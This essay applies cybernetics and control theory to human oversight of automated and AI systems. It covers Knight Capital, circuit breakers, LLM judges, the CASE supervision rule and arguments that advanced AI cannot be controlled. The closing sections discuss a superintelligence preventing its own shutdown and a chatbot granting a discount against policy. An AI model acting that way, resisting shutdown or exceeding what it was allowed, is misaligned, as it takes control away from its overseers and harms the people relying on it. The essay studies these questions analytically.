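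Even so, operators seldom lack raw data. A three-digit dashboard figure carries about 10 bits, some 70 times the weekly minimum for the ranking system. Controlling a fault that doubled every second would take little more than 1 bit a second, far less than an ordinary telephone line carries. But the theorem assumes that the controller interprets each message correctly and acts on it at once. People may take an hour to work out what a figure means and another to find somebody with the authority to act. These delays usually cause an operator to lose control long before the connection runs out of capacity.

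*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that over a noisy link, each growing part of the system needs its own reliable stream of messages. A fixed scale can fail when disturbances have no maximum size, because a dashboard that stops at 100 can't show how far above 100 the true figure is.

Learned systems are rarely linear. *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, shows that the formula for linear systems also gives the lowest feedback data rate needed to hold a nonlinear system at a resting point, with growth factors taken from the linear approximation around that point. But *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) warns that for nonlinear systems, holding a point, staying inside a region and recovering from any starting state are fundamentally different problems.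 *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) adds that a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault. An assessor can use the doubling time of problems in past incidents to estimate a rough minimum rate, but this estimate is not a proven threshold.

### What a bit of feedback is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can achieve. They measure success by how far a controller reduces the entropy of a system's state. Let ΔH_open be the largest reduction the controller can achieve without looking at the system, and let I be the information in bits that it gets by looking. The reduction with feedback then satisfies

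ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

Each bit of information therefore lets the controller reduce uncertainty about the system's state by at most one additional bit. Their example is a system equally likely to be in state 0 or 1, which a controller can either leave alone or flip. Without information about the state, flipping leaves it just as uncertain. With one bit of information, the controller can flip the system only when it is in state 1, so that it always ends in state 0.

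Suppose that staff at the benefits office don't know whether automatic suspension is on. If their only lever is a button that toggles it, they need to find out before pressing it. A button that always switches suspension off produces a known state from any starting point, so staff can use it without checking first, and it contributes to ΔH_open. An operator who will have little time for diagnosis should therefore have some levers of this kind.

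An operator can collect a lot of information and still fall short of the limit by not using it. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* calls a controller optimal in its use of information if the gain from feedback equals the information gathered. Touchette and Lloyd also say that reducing entropy is necessary for control but not enough, since an operator can reliably hold a system in a bad state.

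### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 through an error in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm had received warnings before trading began. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

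| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the code that told Power Peg to stop when an order was complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Technicians install new code that reuses Power Peg's old activation signal. One of them misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins to email staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and sends 97 such messages before trading opens |
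| 9:30 a.m. | Trading opens, and senior staff see large positions building up |
| During the incident | Staff look for the cause while the program keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven servers where it works |
| After about 45 minutes | The orders stop |

The old code on the eighth server kept sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough. Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

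Knight had plenty of information. The emails arrived over a period about twice as long as the incident, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. One part of Knight's own system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to the program that sent the orders. Comparing the orders that left that program with those that entered it would have exposed the fault, and the SEC names this comparison as one of the missing controls.

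Staff also had to watch the position monitor themselves, because it produced no automatic alerts. It didn't display the position limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop further orders. If the positions grew at a constant rate, they passed the limit in about a second. Because the account also held shares from other sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

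Knight could have disconnected the program from the market, which would have worked whatever the cause, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Staff were able to remove the new code quickly, but this would have helped only if that code was at fault. They were wrong about the effect, and customers' orders then activated Power Peg on the other seven servers too.

The order is good evidence of what happened, though Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The firm paid $12 million in the first case brought under a rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the SEC (2013).

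### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than their title, which suggests that a regulator can't succeed without a model of what it regulates. If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", an assessor could infer from an operator's good record that the operator understood the system.

Conant and Ashby consider a system whose state varies and a regulator that responds to each state. The state and the response together determine the outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, and this function is what they mean by a model.

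The review desk for the customer-service bot can illustrate the proof. Suppose that reviewers sometimes block and sometimes correct answers with a certain fault, and that one response leads to outcome A and the other to outcome B. If half of all the desk's cases end in A and half in B, the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. Suppose that always choosing the response that leads to A would move a tenth of all cases from B to A. The split would then be 60 to 40, and the entropy would fall to 0.97 bits. Shifting cases towards the more common of two outcomes always lowers entropy, so a regulator that mixes responses to the same fault cannot be optimal if those responses have different outcomes. If they have the same outcome, mixing them does no harm, but a simpler regulator would use just one.

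The title claims more than the theorem proves. It says "every good regulator", but Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, and they dismiss those as unnecessarily complex. The proof also doesn't cover regulators that are good but not optimal. The model can be trivial, because a regulator that gives the same response to every state counts as a model of the system. As with Ashby's law, the assessor still has to check whether the remaining outcomes are in the acceptable set.

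### Repairs and successors

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. A regulator that simply copies the state would then count as a model without having worked anything out. Wentworth first lets the regulator see only some data about the state. The best simple regulator, meaning one that achieves the highest expected value, then behaves as if it had calculated each state's probability given the data and chosen its response from those probabilities alone. This result does not depend on low entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a similar result for minimum entropy.

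Neither result shows that the regulator performs this calculation. They describe its behaviour, and a lookup table could behave the same way. Wentworth therefore gives four conditions under which a regulator really does have to store a model:

- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Its information arrives in at least two parts, and it has to remember the first part until it decides.
- It stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.
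- The later information can pose many different problems, so that any difference in what the first part implied about the system could change the best decision.

Suppose the night shift at the review desk has watched the bot for eight hours and leaves a note for the morning shift. Nobody knows which problem will come up next, so the note has to contain everything about the bot's condition that could affect any decision. The shortest such note contains the probabilities of the bot's possible conditions, in some form, and nothing else about the night. This is proven for an ideal team that makes perfect decisions and writes the shortest possible notes. Real teams do neither, so the morning shift may do well for months with a note that omits something important.

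A related result in control engineering is the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, a controller can cancel a persistent disturbance completely, even when the system differs slightly from its equations, only if it contains a copy of the process that produces the disturbance. Suppose an outside event adds one unit of exposure to the ranking system every week. Under the rule u = −x1, with no delay, exposure settles 3.3 units above normal, because the lever offsets the weekly addition only while exposure is above normal.

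The operator can remove this excess by also subtracting 0.1 times the sum of all earlier readings. The sum keeps rising until exposure is back at zero, then stays constant and holds the lever at −1. This running sum is a very small model that assumes a constant disturbance. It would not completely cancel a disturbance that rose and fell with the seasons. To do that, the rule would also need something that follows the seasons.

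In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, but only by treating "having a model" as a matter of interpretation. An observer first chooses a good set of states, much like an acceptable set. A regulator counts as good if this set contains a group of states that the regulator and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer can then list the states of the surroundings that can occur with it in that group, and treat the list as the regulator's belief about its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new information.

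The beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop holding a door open has only one internal state, so an observer can interpret it as always believing that the door is where it should be. It satisfies the theorem, and so does a detective whose beliefs change with the evidence as she rules out suspects one by one. Virgo and colleagues prove the theorem only for systems that change in discrete steps and involve no chance. They conclude that it gives designers no reason to always start by building a model.

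An assessor therefore can't infer understanding from a good record. A ranking weight that nobody has touched for a year is a good regulator, in their sense, of a feed that stays calm by itself. To find out whether the operator has a useful model, the assessor has to ask the operator to predict, for example, how far exposure will fall if the weight moves by one unit, and then compare the prediction with what happens.

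### What the operator needs to know

The model an operator needs can be much simpler than the system. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a room thermostat keeps the temperature steady without modelling or learning anything. The thermostat does rely on one fact, that opening the valve warms the room, but its designer supplied that fact. Similarly, the rule u = −x1 uses no information about creators. When there is no delay, the rule works if the operator knows which way the lever acts and roughly how strongly.

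The longer the delay, the more the operator has to know. With two weeks' delay, the operator has to know the lever's strength well enough to keep the gain between 0.7 and 0.93. If the operator uses equations to estimate the present exposure, those equations have to be right as well. In an emergency there may be no time to see whether one response works before trying another. Knight's staff needed to know what would happen if they removed the new code, and they could have learned that by testing the removal on a server not connected to the market.

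Retraining can make an operator's correct knowledge out of date. Suppose the ranking operator uses a gain of 0.8 with two weeks' delay, and retraining makes each unit of the lever 25% more effective. The same rule now acts like a gain of 1, which brings back the growing swings shown in the first table. The rule fails if the lever becomes more than about 16% stronger or 12.5% weaker. Without the delay, the lever could become almost 80% stronger before the rule failed.

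Users can have the same effect by adapting. If creators learn to respond more quickly to exposure, so that each unit of exposure adds 0.35 units of supply instead of 0.3, the gain has to be at least 0.9 to stop the growth. At a gain of 0.8, exposure and supply would grow by about 0.8% a week after the swings had died down, which could go unnoticed for months. Spammers also change the system in this way when they reword their messages.

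Conant and Ashby anticipated part of this problem. Their theorem applies only while the probabilities of the system's states stay roughly constant, and they note that the model must change when the system does. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about AI agents, which act through other software that may change without notice. They argue that an agent that treats its documentation as the truth can't detect when it no longer matches the software. They recommend that agents treat what they know as a hypothesis and try low-stakes actions before consequential ones. They don't test this approach, but the advice suits human operators too.

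Written descriptions can also be wrong from the start. Knight's compliance staff began to list the firm's systems and controls in 2011. According to the SEC, the list left out important trading systems, and it still had gaps and some mistakes in the summer of 2012. One trading group that was missing from the list until July 2012 had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it traded on test data by mistake. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

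An operator can look for such mismatches by predicting each reading and comparing it with the actual one. If the lever stands at −4 and retraining has made it 25% stronger, exposure falls by one unit more than predicted, which is easy to see when readings are accurate to 0.1. If the lever stands at −0.2, the difference is only 0.05, too small to distinguish from reading error. Routine operation therefore checks the operator's knowledge only for the levers and settings in regular use, so the operator has to test emergency levers separately after each retraining.

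## What can be done when a test fails

By Ashby's inequality, the variety of outcomes is at least V_D − K − V_R bits. An operator who is too weak for the disturbances can therefore lower the variety of the disturbances (V_D), raise the buffering (K), raise the variety of responses (V_R) or accept more outcomes.

The review desk, which has four responses to 64 equally common kinds of fault, can illustrate all four remedies. Without buffering, at least 16 outcomes remain. If the company can tolerate only four outcomes, it has to make up a factor of four, or 2 bits.

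| Remedy | What the company might do | Least variety of outcomes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer disturbances | Stop the bot from answering on topics that cause 48 of the 64 faults | 16 / 4 = 4 | Customers with questions on those topics |
| More buffering | Delay orders for a day, so that faults in groups of four end alike | 64 / (4 × 4) = 4 | Every customer, by waiting |
| More responses | Train reviewers to use 16 responses | 64 / 16 = 4 | The company |
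| Wider acceptable set | Tolerate 16 outcomes | 16 | Customers who get the worse outcomes |

Remedies can be combined. Halving the number of kinds of fault and doubling the number of responses would also reduce the figure to four. All these figures are minimums, so 16 badly chosen responses could still leave more than four outcomes.

The same device can often go in either of two rows. Ashby noted that in a large system one can draw the boundary between the disturbances and the system in several equally reasonable ways. A spam filter reduces the disturbances if it is outside the boundary and adds buffering if it is inside. An assessor can count the filter in either row, but not in both.

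### Restricting actions and inputs

Restricting what a system can do reduces its variety. For example, a bot that cannot issue refunds will never issue a wrong one. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) recommends giving each AI agent access only to the tools it needs and sending every request through a gateway that checks it. It also puts spending limits in the gateway instead of the prompt, since a model may ignore an instruction but cannot spend money that the gateway does not release. These restrictions also prevent the agent from doing some useful work, so staff must do it by hand. If they ask for exceptions instead, each exception restores some of the variety.

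Stock markets temporarily restrict trading when prices fall sharply. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. A halt removes almost every move available to traders, and it can take effect before anyone knows why prices are falling.

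The 7% rule halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index never reached the 13% threshold, but on the first three days it closed below the level that triggered the halt. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. This is fairly weak evidence, because nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts, and some members of the group operated the halts themselves.

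China's experience was worse. It introduced halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016, the market reached both thresholds on two days in the first week, and China then suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which can speed up the fall. An assessor should therefore check whether people behave differently as a limit approaches. Halts also directly harm anyone who urgently needs to sell, because they have to wait.

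### Caps, reserves and reversible decisions

Buffering lets the disturbance arrive but reduces its effect. In the ranking system, the operator has about a week after a surge of 9 units before the one-unit lever is too weak to stop the growth, and about seven weeks after a surge of 5. If the platform capped excess exposure at 5 units, the operator would have about seven weeks after either surge. However, the cap would also limit the exposure of alarming reports about a real emergency.

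A wrong decision does less harm if the operator can reverse it in time. Telukunta and colleagues suggest pairing an agent's actions with reversing actions that the gateway can carry out. This works for an order the supplier has not yet shipped, but not for a confidential message somebody has read. The operator has to keep records of what to undo, and may have to delay some actions until the time for reversing them has passed.

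Reserves can fix one failure but cause another. The benefits office could set up a fund to pay everyone whose suspension is still in place on payday. The 210 honest claimants who now miss a payment would get their money, but so would the 100 fraudulent claimants whom the model catches, if caseworkers have left their suspensions in place. The office would then meet its standard for honest claimants but exceed its limit of 60 fraudulent claimants paid.

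### Sensors, levers and staff

The ranking operator can infer the supply of creators from two exposure readings, with an error of up to 0.375 units. A direct count accurate to 0.1 units would be better, and would let the operator tell a surge from a rise in supply without waiting a week. But someone would have to decide who counts as a creator of sensational items and keep that definition up to date.

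Adding a new lever can make a larger difference. Suppose the platform could pay creators to make other things, and each unit of payment changed supply by one unit. That change would then take a control energy of 1 and one week, compared with 13.9 and two weeks through exposure alone. But the payments would cost money, and some people might start making sensational items so that they could be paid to stop.

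Adding staff helps only if staff numbers limit the channel's capacity, and many more staff may be needed. The platform with 1,000 moderators and 2 million difficult posts a day would need 5,000 moderators to decide every one of those posts. Operators therefore often delegate the work to software.

### How a small regulator can select a larger one

Ashby thought that a regulator could produce another regulator with more capacity than its own. He compared this to a crane. The driver only moves the controls, and fuel supplies the power that lifts the load, so the driver can lift things that no person could lift unaided.

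Selection can likewise come from an outside source. Ashby treated designing a machine as selecting it from all the machines one might have built, and measured the selection in bits. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. If one person makes a 2-bit selection and another a 3-bit selection, something else has to supply the remaining 0.7 bits, such as the toss of a coin. The designer therefore doesn't have to supply the whole selection, as long as other sources supply the rest.

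The designer doesn't need to know in advance which machine will work, either. Ashby described a device that receives only two signals, "good" and "bad". It keeps changing while the signal is "bad" and stops when the signal is "good". If somebody connects it to another machine so that only acceptable states produce the "good" signal, the two can come to rest together only in an acceptable state.

Searching this way can take far too long unless the designer can rule out whole groups of possibilities. Ashby estimated that finding one particular atom in the visible universe would take just over four minutes at one question a second, if each answer halved the candidates. Testing the atoms one by one, even at a million a second, would take more centuries than he could write out across his page. A machine with 50 settings of 25 values each has about 10⁷⁰ combinations, but if each setting affects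 a separate part that the designer can test alone, 1,250 tests are enough. An operator should therefore prefer a monitor whose parts can be tested separately.

The manager of the benefits office could use this approach to choose among 32 programs that check suspensions. Picking one is a 5-bit selection, which the manager can make by running all 32 on the same few hundred fully investigated claims. The chosen program can then check every suspension, which the manager could not do alone. Most of the information built into it came from its training data.

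The manager still has to check that programs with high scores leave fewer honest claimants unpaid, and don't just agree with past caseworkers. Even the best of 32 programs may be inadequate. Its score may also be partly due to luck, so the manager should test it again on fresh claims.

### Beer's viable system model

Stafford Beer, a British operations researcher, applied Ashby's ideas to organisations in his book *Brain of the Firm* (1972). His viable system model divides an organisation that can survive in a changing environment into five functions. On a social platform they might look like this:

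- System 1 does the work, for example through a moderation team for each language.
- System 2 coordinates the teams, so that they don't treat the same video differently.
- System 3 sets their rules and resources, and audits their work.
- System 4 looks outward and ahead, for instance to new kinds of spam.
- System 5 sets policy and balances present needs against future ones.

Each team in System 1 contains the same five functions on a smaller scale. It deals with most of its own disturbances, so the level above has to handle only what is left. If teams settle 95% of 2 million difficult posts and regional managers settle 95% of the rest, head office receives 5,000.

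Beer also included an alert that moves up the organisation when a unit's performance departs significantly from what it should be able to achieve and nobody corrects the problem in time. Telukunta and colleagues propose a version that skips the intermediate levels and goes straight to a responsible executive. Such an alert might have saved time at Knight Capital, where staff generally didn't read the warning emails.

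Head office can't judge the teams by how few cases they escalate. A team that closes files unread escalates as few as one that does excellent work, so the audits in System 3 have to examine the posts themselves. Organisations in Latin America, especially in Uruguay and Colombia, used Beer's model extensively in the 1980s and 1990s. This shows that people found it usable, but not that those organisations regulated better than others. Unlike Ashby's law, the model is a design, so trust in it has to be based on results.

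### Language-model judges

Many operators now use a second language model, called a judge, to check the first. The judge's inputs matter because, like a thermostat, it may detect only errors and not the disturbances that cause them.

Ashby explained why such error-controlled regulation can never be perfect. If the regulator held the outcome completely steady, the outcome would carry no information about the disturbances, and the regulator would have nothing to respond to. This kind of regulation can still be very useful when outcomes worsen gradually, because small errors give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones.

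*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) argues that a judge that sees only an answer is in the thermostat's position. In one example, a chatbot had three passages about building costs and wrongly replied that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

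Their October 2026 paper also measured what happens when a system acts on a judge's reports. Two small language models had answered instructions that set requirements such as length and format. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 300 of these answers. When it reported faults in an answer, the model that wrote it revised it once. A program then measured the share of requirements that the 300 answers met. The score is the change in that share, so −0.120 means a fall of 12 percentage points. In the main comparison, the researchers varied how many of the requirements the judge saw. The last two rows come from other runs on the same answers.

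| Feedback to the model | Change in the share of requirements met |
|---|---|
| From a judge that saw none of the requirements | −0.120 |
| From a judge that saw 63% of them | +0.042 |
| From a judge that saw all of them | +0.048 |
| None, only an instruction to revise | +0.059 |
| The checking program's own list of failures | +0.074 |

The uninformed judge did harm because the models acted on its false complaints. In a larger run with 1,080 answers, its reports led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. With only an instruction to revise, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. The damage grew with further rounds, and after three rounds with the uninformed judge, the share of requirements met had fallen from 85% to 68%.

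Even the fully informed judge did no better in one round than telling the models to revise. After three rounds, the models met about 93% of requirements with the judge and 90% with only the instruction to revise. A test of a judge therefore needs a comparison without the judge, as in Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons.

The judge's feedback helped much more when the judge saw 63% of the requirements than when it saw none, but this result comes from a single set of runs and doesn't show where between those two points the benefit appears. The researchers had meant to show the judge half the requirements, and they presented the partial list in a different form from the full instruction. A separate test came closer to ordinary use, where a judge may see a customer's request but not the company's hidden instructions. With only the request, the judge's feedback still lowered the share by 8 points.

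The comparison by Kumar and colleagues is doubtful as a test of requisite variety, although they present it as one. The requirements define which answers are acceptable, so a judge that can't see them lacks the target. In Ashby's diagram of control, that information comes from the controller, not the disturbance. The result shows that a regulator needs information about its goal, but is weaker evidence about how many responses it needs. Kumar and colleagues also report that most of their numerical predictions from the theory failed.

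Their practical advice doesn't depend on the theory. They tested how well three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, could tell whether claims matched a source document. The worst judge with the document scored 0.775 and the best judge without it scored 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. An operator with a poor judge should therefore check what information the judge receives before paying for a better model.

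### Does delegation only move the problem?

An operator who can't check the system now has to check the monitor, which may be just as hard. Ashby anticipated this objection and accepted that any regulator somebody makes must come from an earlier one, but he answered that the series began with natural selection. That explains how good regulators can exist. But natural selection eliminated bad regulators through the deaths of the organisms that had them, so it doesn't help an operator who has to judge a monitor before it fails.

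Delegation helps if checking the monitor takes less work than checking the system. This is often true when the operator can establish the right answer for a random sample of cases. If the monitor catches all 300 known mistakes in such a sample, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 similar mistakes. The sample can be the same size whether the monitor handles a thousand cases a month or a billion.

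The advantage shrinks when failures must be very rare. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1 mistake in 100,000 requires testing it on about 300,000 known mistakes. The advantage can disappear if the right answer takes years to emerge, or if the monitor changes before the operator has finished testing it. In those cases the sceptic is right that the operator now has two unchecked systems instead of one.

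A second monitor adds little if it misses the same things as the first. Suppose the benefits office reviews all 300 mistaken suspensions each month and, before payday, lifts those it recognises as mistaken. A reviewer who recognises 80% leaves 60 honest claimants unpaid. A second reviewer who independently recognises 80% of those would leave 12, which is within the limit of 20. But suppose 30 of the 60 have a wrong income record that both reviewers rely on. The second reviewer then leaves 36, and adding more reviewers with the same file cannot bring the figure below 30, though telephoning employers to check the income could.

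Telukunta and colleagues ran into this problem when they used language models to sort 363 reports of possible AI failures. Two differently worded prompts to the same model led to 16 disagreements. When they gave a model from another company the same prompt, there were 32. Resolving these added 13 failures that the first process had left out, although the researchers later removed one of them. Agreement between two copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Kumar and colleagues scored revised answers with a program because a second judge that shared the first one's errors would have counted those errors as improvements.

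### The CASE proposal

The CASE framework, published in August 2026, tries to turn requisite variety into a rule for deploying AI agents. It assigns control theory to single agents, the theory of complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, cybernetics to the people who supervise them, and engineering operations to the whole collection. The rule for supervision is

V_human × G ≥ V_agents.

V_human is the variety that the supervisors can handle unaided, and V_agents is the variety of the agents' behaviour. G is the gain from aids such as automatic sorting, summaries and rules for escalating difficult cases. The condition must hold at the busiest time, not just on average. If it fails, the organisation must not deploy the agents.

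Telukunta and colleagues warn that making agents easier to deploy also makes them harder to supervise. Ten agents can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred in 4,950, while the number of supervisors may stay the same. The researchers conclude that an organisation should pay for faster deployment and better supervision together.

If the two varieties are counts, the formula matches Ashby's law for a single acceptable outcome, with G covering both buffering and extra responses. But much of what agents do needs no response, so counting all of it would block safe systems. Telukunta and colleagues also give an entropy version, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O the oversight. This holds for any two variables, because one can't carry more information about the other than it contains. Even a supervisor who decided by tossing a coin would satisfy it, so it can't serve as a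 test.

Nobody has yet shown that the rule works. Telukunta and colleagues studied public records of 62 failures, 22 software tools and 35 deployments. They found that 51 of the failures involved more than one of their four levels, and that no tool fully covered interactions between agents. All 35 deployments fell into the lowest band of the framework's own scale, but the scoring treated a lack of public evidence as a lack of capability. These studies suggest where supervision is missing, but they don't compare organisations that apply the rule with those that don't, or show that anyone can measure its quantities reliably. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in practice, and call for independent trials in several organisations.

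### Accepting less, or not deploying

The operator can also pass a failed test by widening the acceptable set. Ashby called lowering the standard a "somewhat trivial" solution but advised readers not to forget it. Sometimes the original standard was stricter than anyone needed, for example if it required an answer within one minute when customers are happy to wait five.

In other cases, loosening a limit harms people other than the operator. The benefits office could meet its first limit by raising it from 20 honest claimants left unpaid a month to 210, but that wouldn't help any of them. Someone who answers to the claimants should therefore make the decision, and the assessment sheet should show the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change. Otherwise an operator can pass any test by changing the limit after seeing the results.

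If no affordable mix of remedies is enough, the operator can only decide not to deploy the system, or withdraw it. But without automatic suspension, the benefits office would pay the 100 fraudulent claims the model now stops each month, which is also over its limit. To meet its standard without the model, it would need investigators who could stop at least 40 of them, and more if there is fraud below the present cut-off. If it can't afford the investigators, it will fail its standard either way and has to decide openly which failure is worse.

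Withdrawing a system that is already in use is also a means of control, and it may not work when the operator needs it. Caseworkers who have relied on scores for five years may no longer know how to choose which claims to investigate. Telukunta and colleagues recommend practising shutdowns every three months and recording how long they take. The benefits office could also run one district without the model for a week to see whether its staff can still do the work.

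## Does Ashby's law show that capable AI cannot be controlled?

Some writers think that no remedy would be enough for a sufficiently capable AI system. Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to support them with a short argument:

1. A capable AI system can do more different things than its overseers have responses for.
2. Each of those things is a disturbance that needs its own response.
3. A regulator with too few responses cannot keep outcomes in the acceptable set.
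4. So nobody can control a capable AI system.

The third premise is sound if "too few" allows for buffering and for the size of the acceptable set. The other two premises and the inference to the conclusion need closer examination.

### What the impossibility writers claim

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a simple noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable. He claims to prove that no type of control can provide both control and safety "with 100% certainty".

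Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control, using a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy's objection to explicit control is the order "Disobey!", which the car violates whatever it does. He argues that delegated control leaves people neither safe nor in control if a superintelligence's values differ from theirs. He describes the other two types as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

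Yampolskiy cites Ashby's law as supporting evidence, but he uses it differently from the short argument above because he treats the AI as the regulator. He thinks the AI needs enormous variety to act safely in a world of nearly unlimited possibilities, and that nobody can limit its creative outputs without removing variety it needs. He also says that people cannot model a superintelligence and that Ashby showed a model to be necessary. But the theorem behind that last claim defines "model" so broadly that even a rule that always gives the same response counts as one.

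Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, summarise the same work in stronger terms and say that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. But they also say people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, so they don't treat all control as futile.

Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, presents a different argument, by the philosopher Forrest Landry, about machinery that learns and that maintains and replaces its own parts without human help. Here too the AI is the controller. To keep the effects of its parts safe, it would have to detect those effects, model its surroundings, simulate what will happen, compare the result with its values and correct any deviation, and every step misses something. Ellen grants that all control is incomplete, so the question is whether the control available exceeds the control needed.

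Ellen and Landry think it does not. They argue that parts whose effects help them persist and multiply will become more common, whatever the machinery's original goals. These parts need conditions that would kill people, such as temperatures above 1,400 degrees used to make chips, so the machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of another work by Landry, calls lasting alignment from outside "strictly impossible". Ellen's post leaves out the formal reasoning and cites the good regulator theorem rather than requisite variety.

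### Which actions are disturbances

The first premise is true, but it is also true of simple things. A panel of 300 lamps has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, far more than anyone could list. In *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, Fischer examines a claim by Ranulph Glanville that strict control of even modest systems exceeds the computing limits of the planet. Yet one person can keep the panel dark by switching off any lamp that is on, which takes at most 300 simple decisions.

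This works because the lamps don't affect one another. Ashby called such systems reducible and thought that most of the world is like this. If it weren't, turning a page might change the lights and move the table, and he concluded that regulation would then be impossible. So the number of things a system can do matters less than how much its parts interact. A hundred AI agents that exchange messages are harder to regulate than a hundred that work alone, even if each agent has the same abilities.

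The second premise treats everything the system can do as a disturbance, but many of the system's actions are responses. A customer-service bot that gives 10,000 different answers to 10,000 different questions uses its variety on the company's behalf. If it had only ten answers, most customers would get an unsuitable one. The same ability creates disturbances when the bot acts against the company's goals, as when Air Canada's chatbot, in a case Chin and colleagues cite, offered a discount that broke company policy. An assessor who counts all of a bot's possible answers as disturbances therefore puts most of them on the wrong side of Ashby's inequality.

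Yampolskiy avoids this mistake by treating the AI as the regulator, but his inference has another gap. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 possible actions and faces 100 kinds of problem. If its operator forbids 200 dangerous actions, the system can still deal with every problem as long as one suitable action remains for each. Ashby's law does not determine whether one remains, because that depends on the specific actions and problems.

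Many real disturbances never affect an outcome that anyone cares about, and many others can share a response. The operator needs only enough responses to have a suitable one for every disturbance. If shutting the system down always works, always happens in time and always has acceptable results, the operator needs only that one response, however many things the system can do.

Any of those conditions can fail. The stop can come too late, as when Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its program. Its consequences can be unacceptable, for example if stopping a benefits system leaves honest claimants unpaid. The stop control itself can also fail, as it might if a superintelligence prevented its own shutdown. An assessor has to check for these failures directly, because counting the system's abilities won't reveal them.

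### Chosen goals and delegated control

A surgeon could harm a patient in hundreds of ways, but a hospital doesn't prepare a response to each, because surgeons normally want their patients to recover. Well-chosen goals could reduce an AI system's harmful variety in the same way. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Everitt and Hutter as saying that people's one key advantage over a more intelligent system is that they decide its goals.

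He answers that aligned control only trades some safety for some control. A commenter on *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* objects that he examines two extremes and doesn't support the claim that nothing between them can work. The objection is fair, but designers may still not know how to give a system the goals they intend. In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen responds to a similar point by saying that alignment itself requires feedback loops. That is true, but the AI would run those loops, so the limited variety of its human overseers would no longer be the obstacle.

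People can also delegate oversight to regulators with more capacity than their own. Ashby imagined twenty men who cannot hold 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature by working the controls themselves. They may succeed as mechanics who maintain air-conditioners, because each machine measures the temperature of its own room. In another example, a water-bath needs 36,500 corrections a year, each a choice between warmer and cooler. Someone who makes 1,000 such choices in building a thermostat gets all 36,500 corrections from it. Overseers therefore don't need to match a system's variety themselves, but they do need some way to check the regulators they rely on.

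The conclusion also depends on what counts as control. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. Nobody has that kind of control over a car or an employee. Sensible managers don't give the order "Disobey!", which would put an employee in the same position as Yampolskiy's car.

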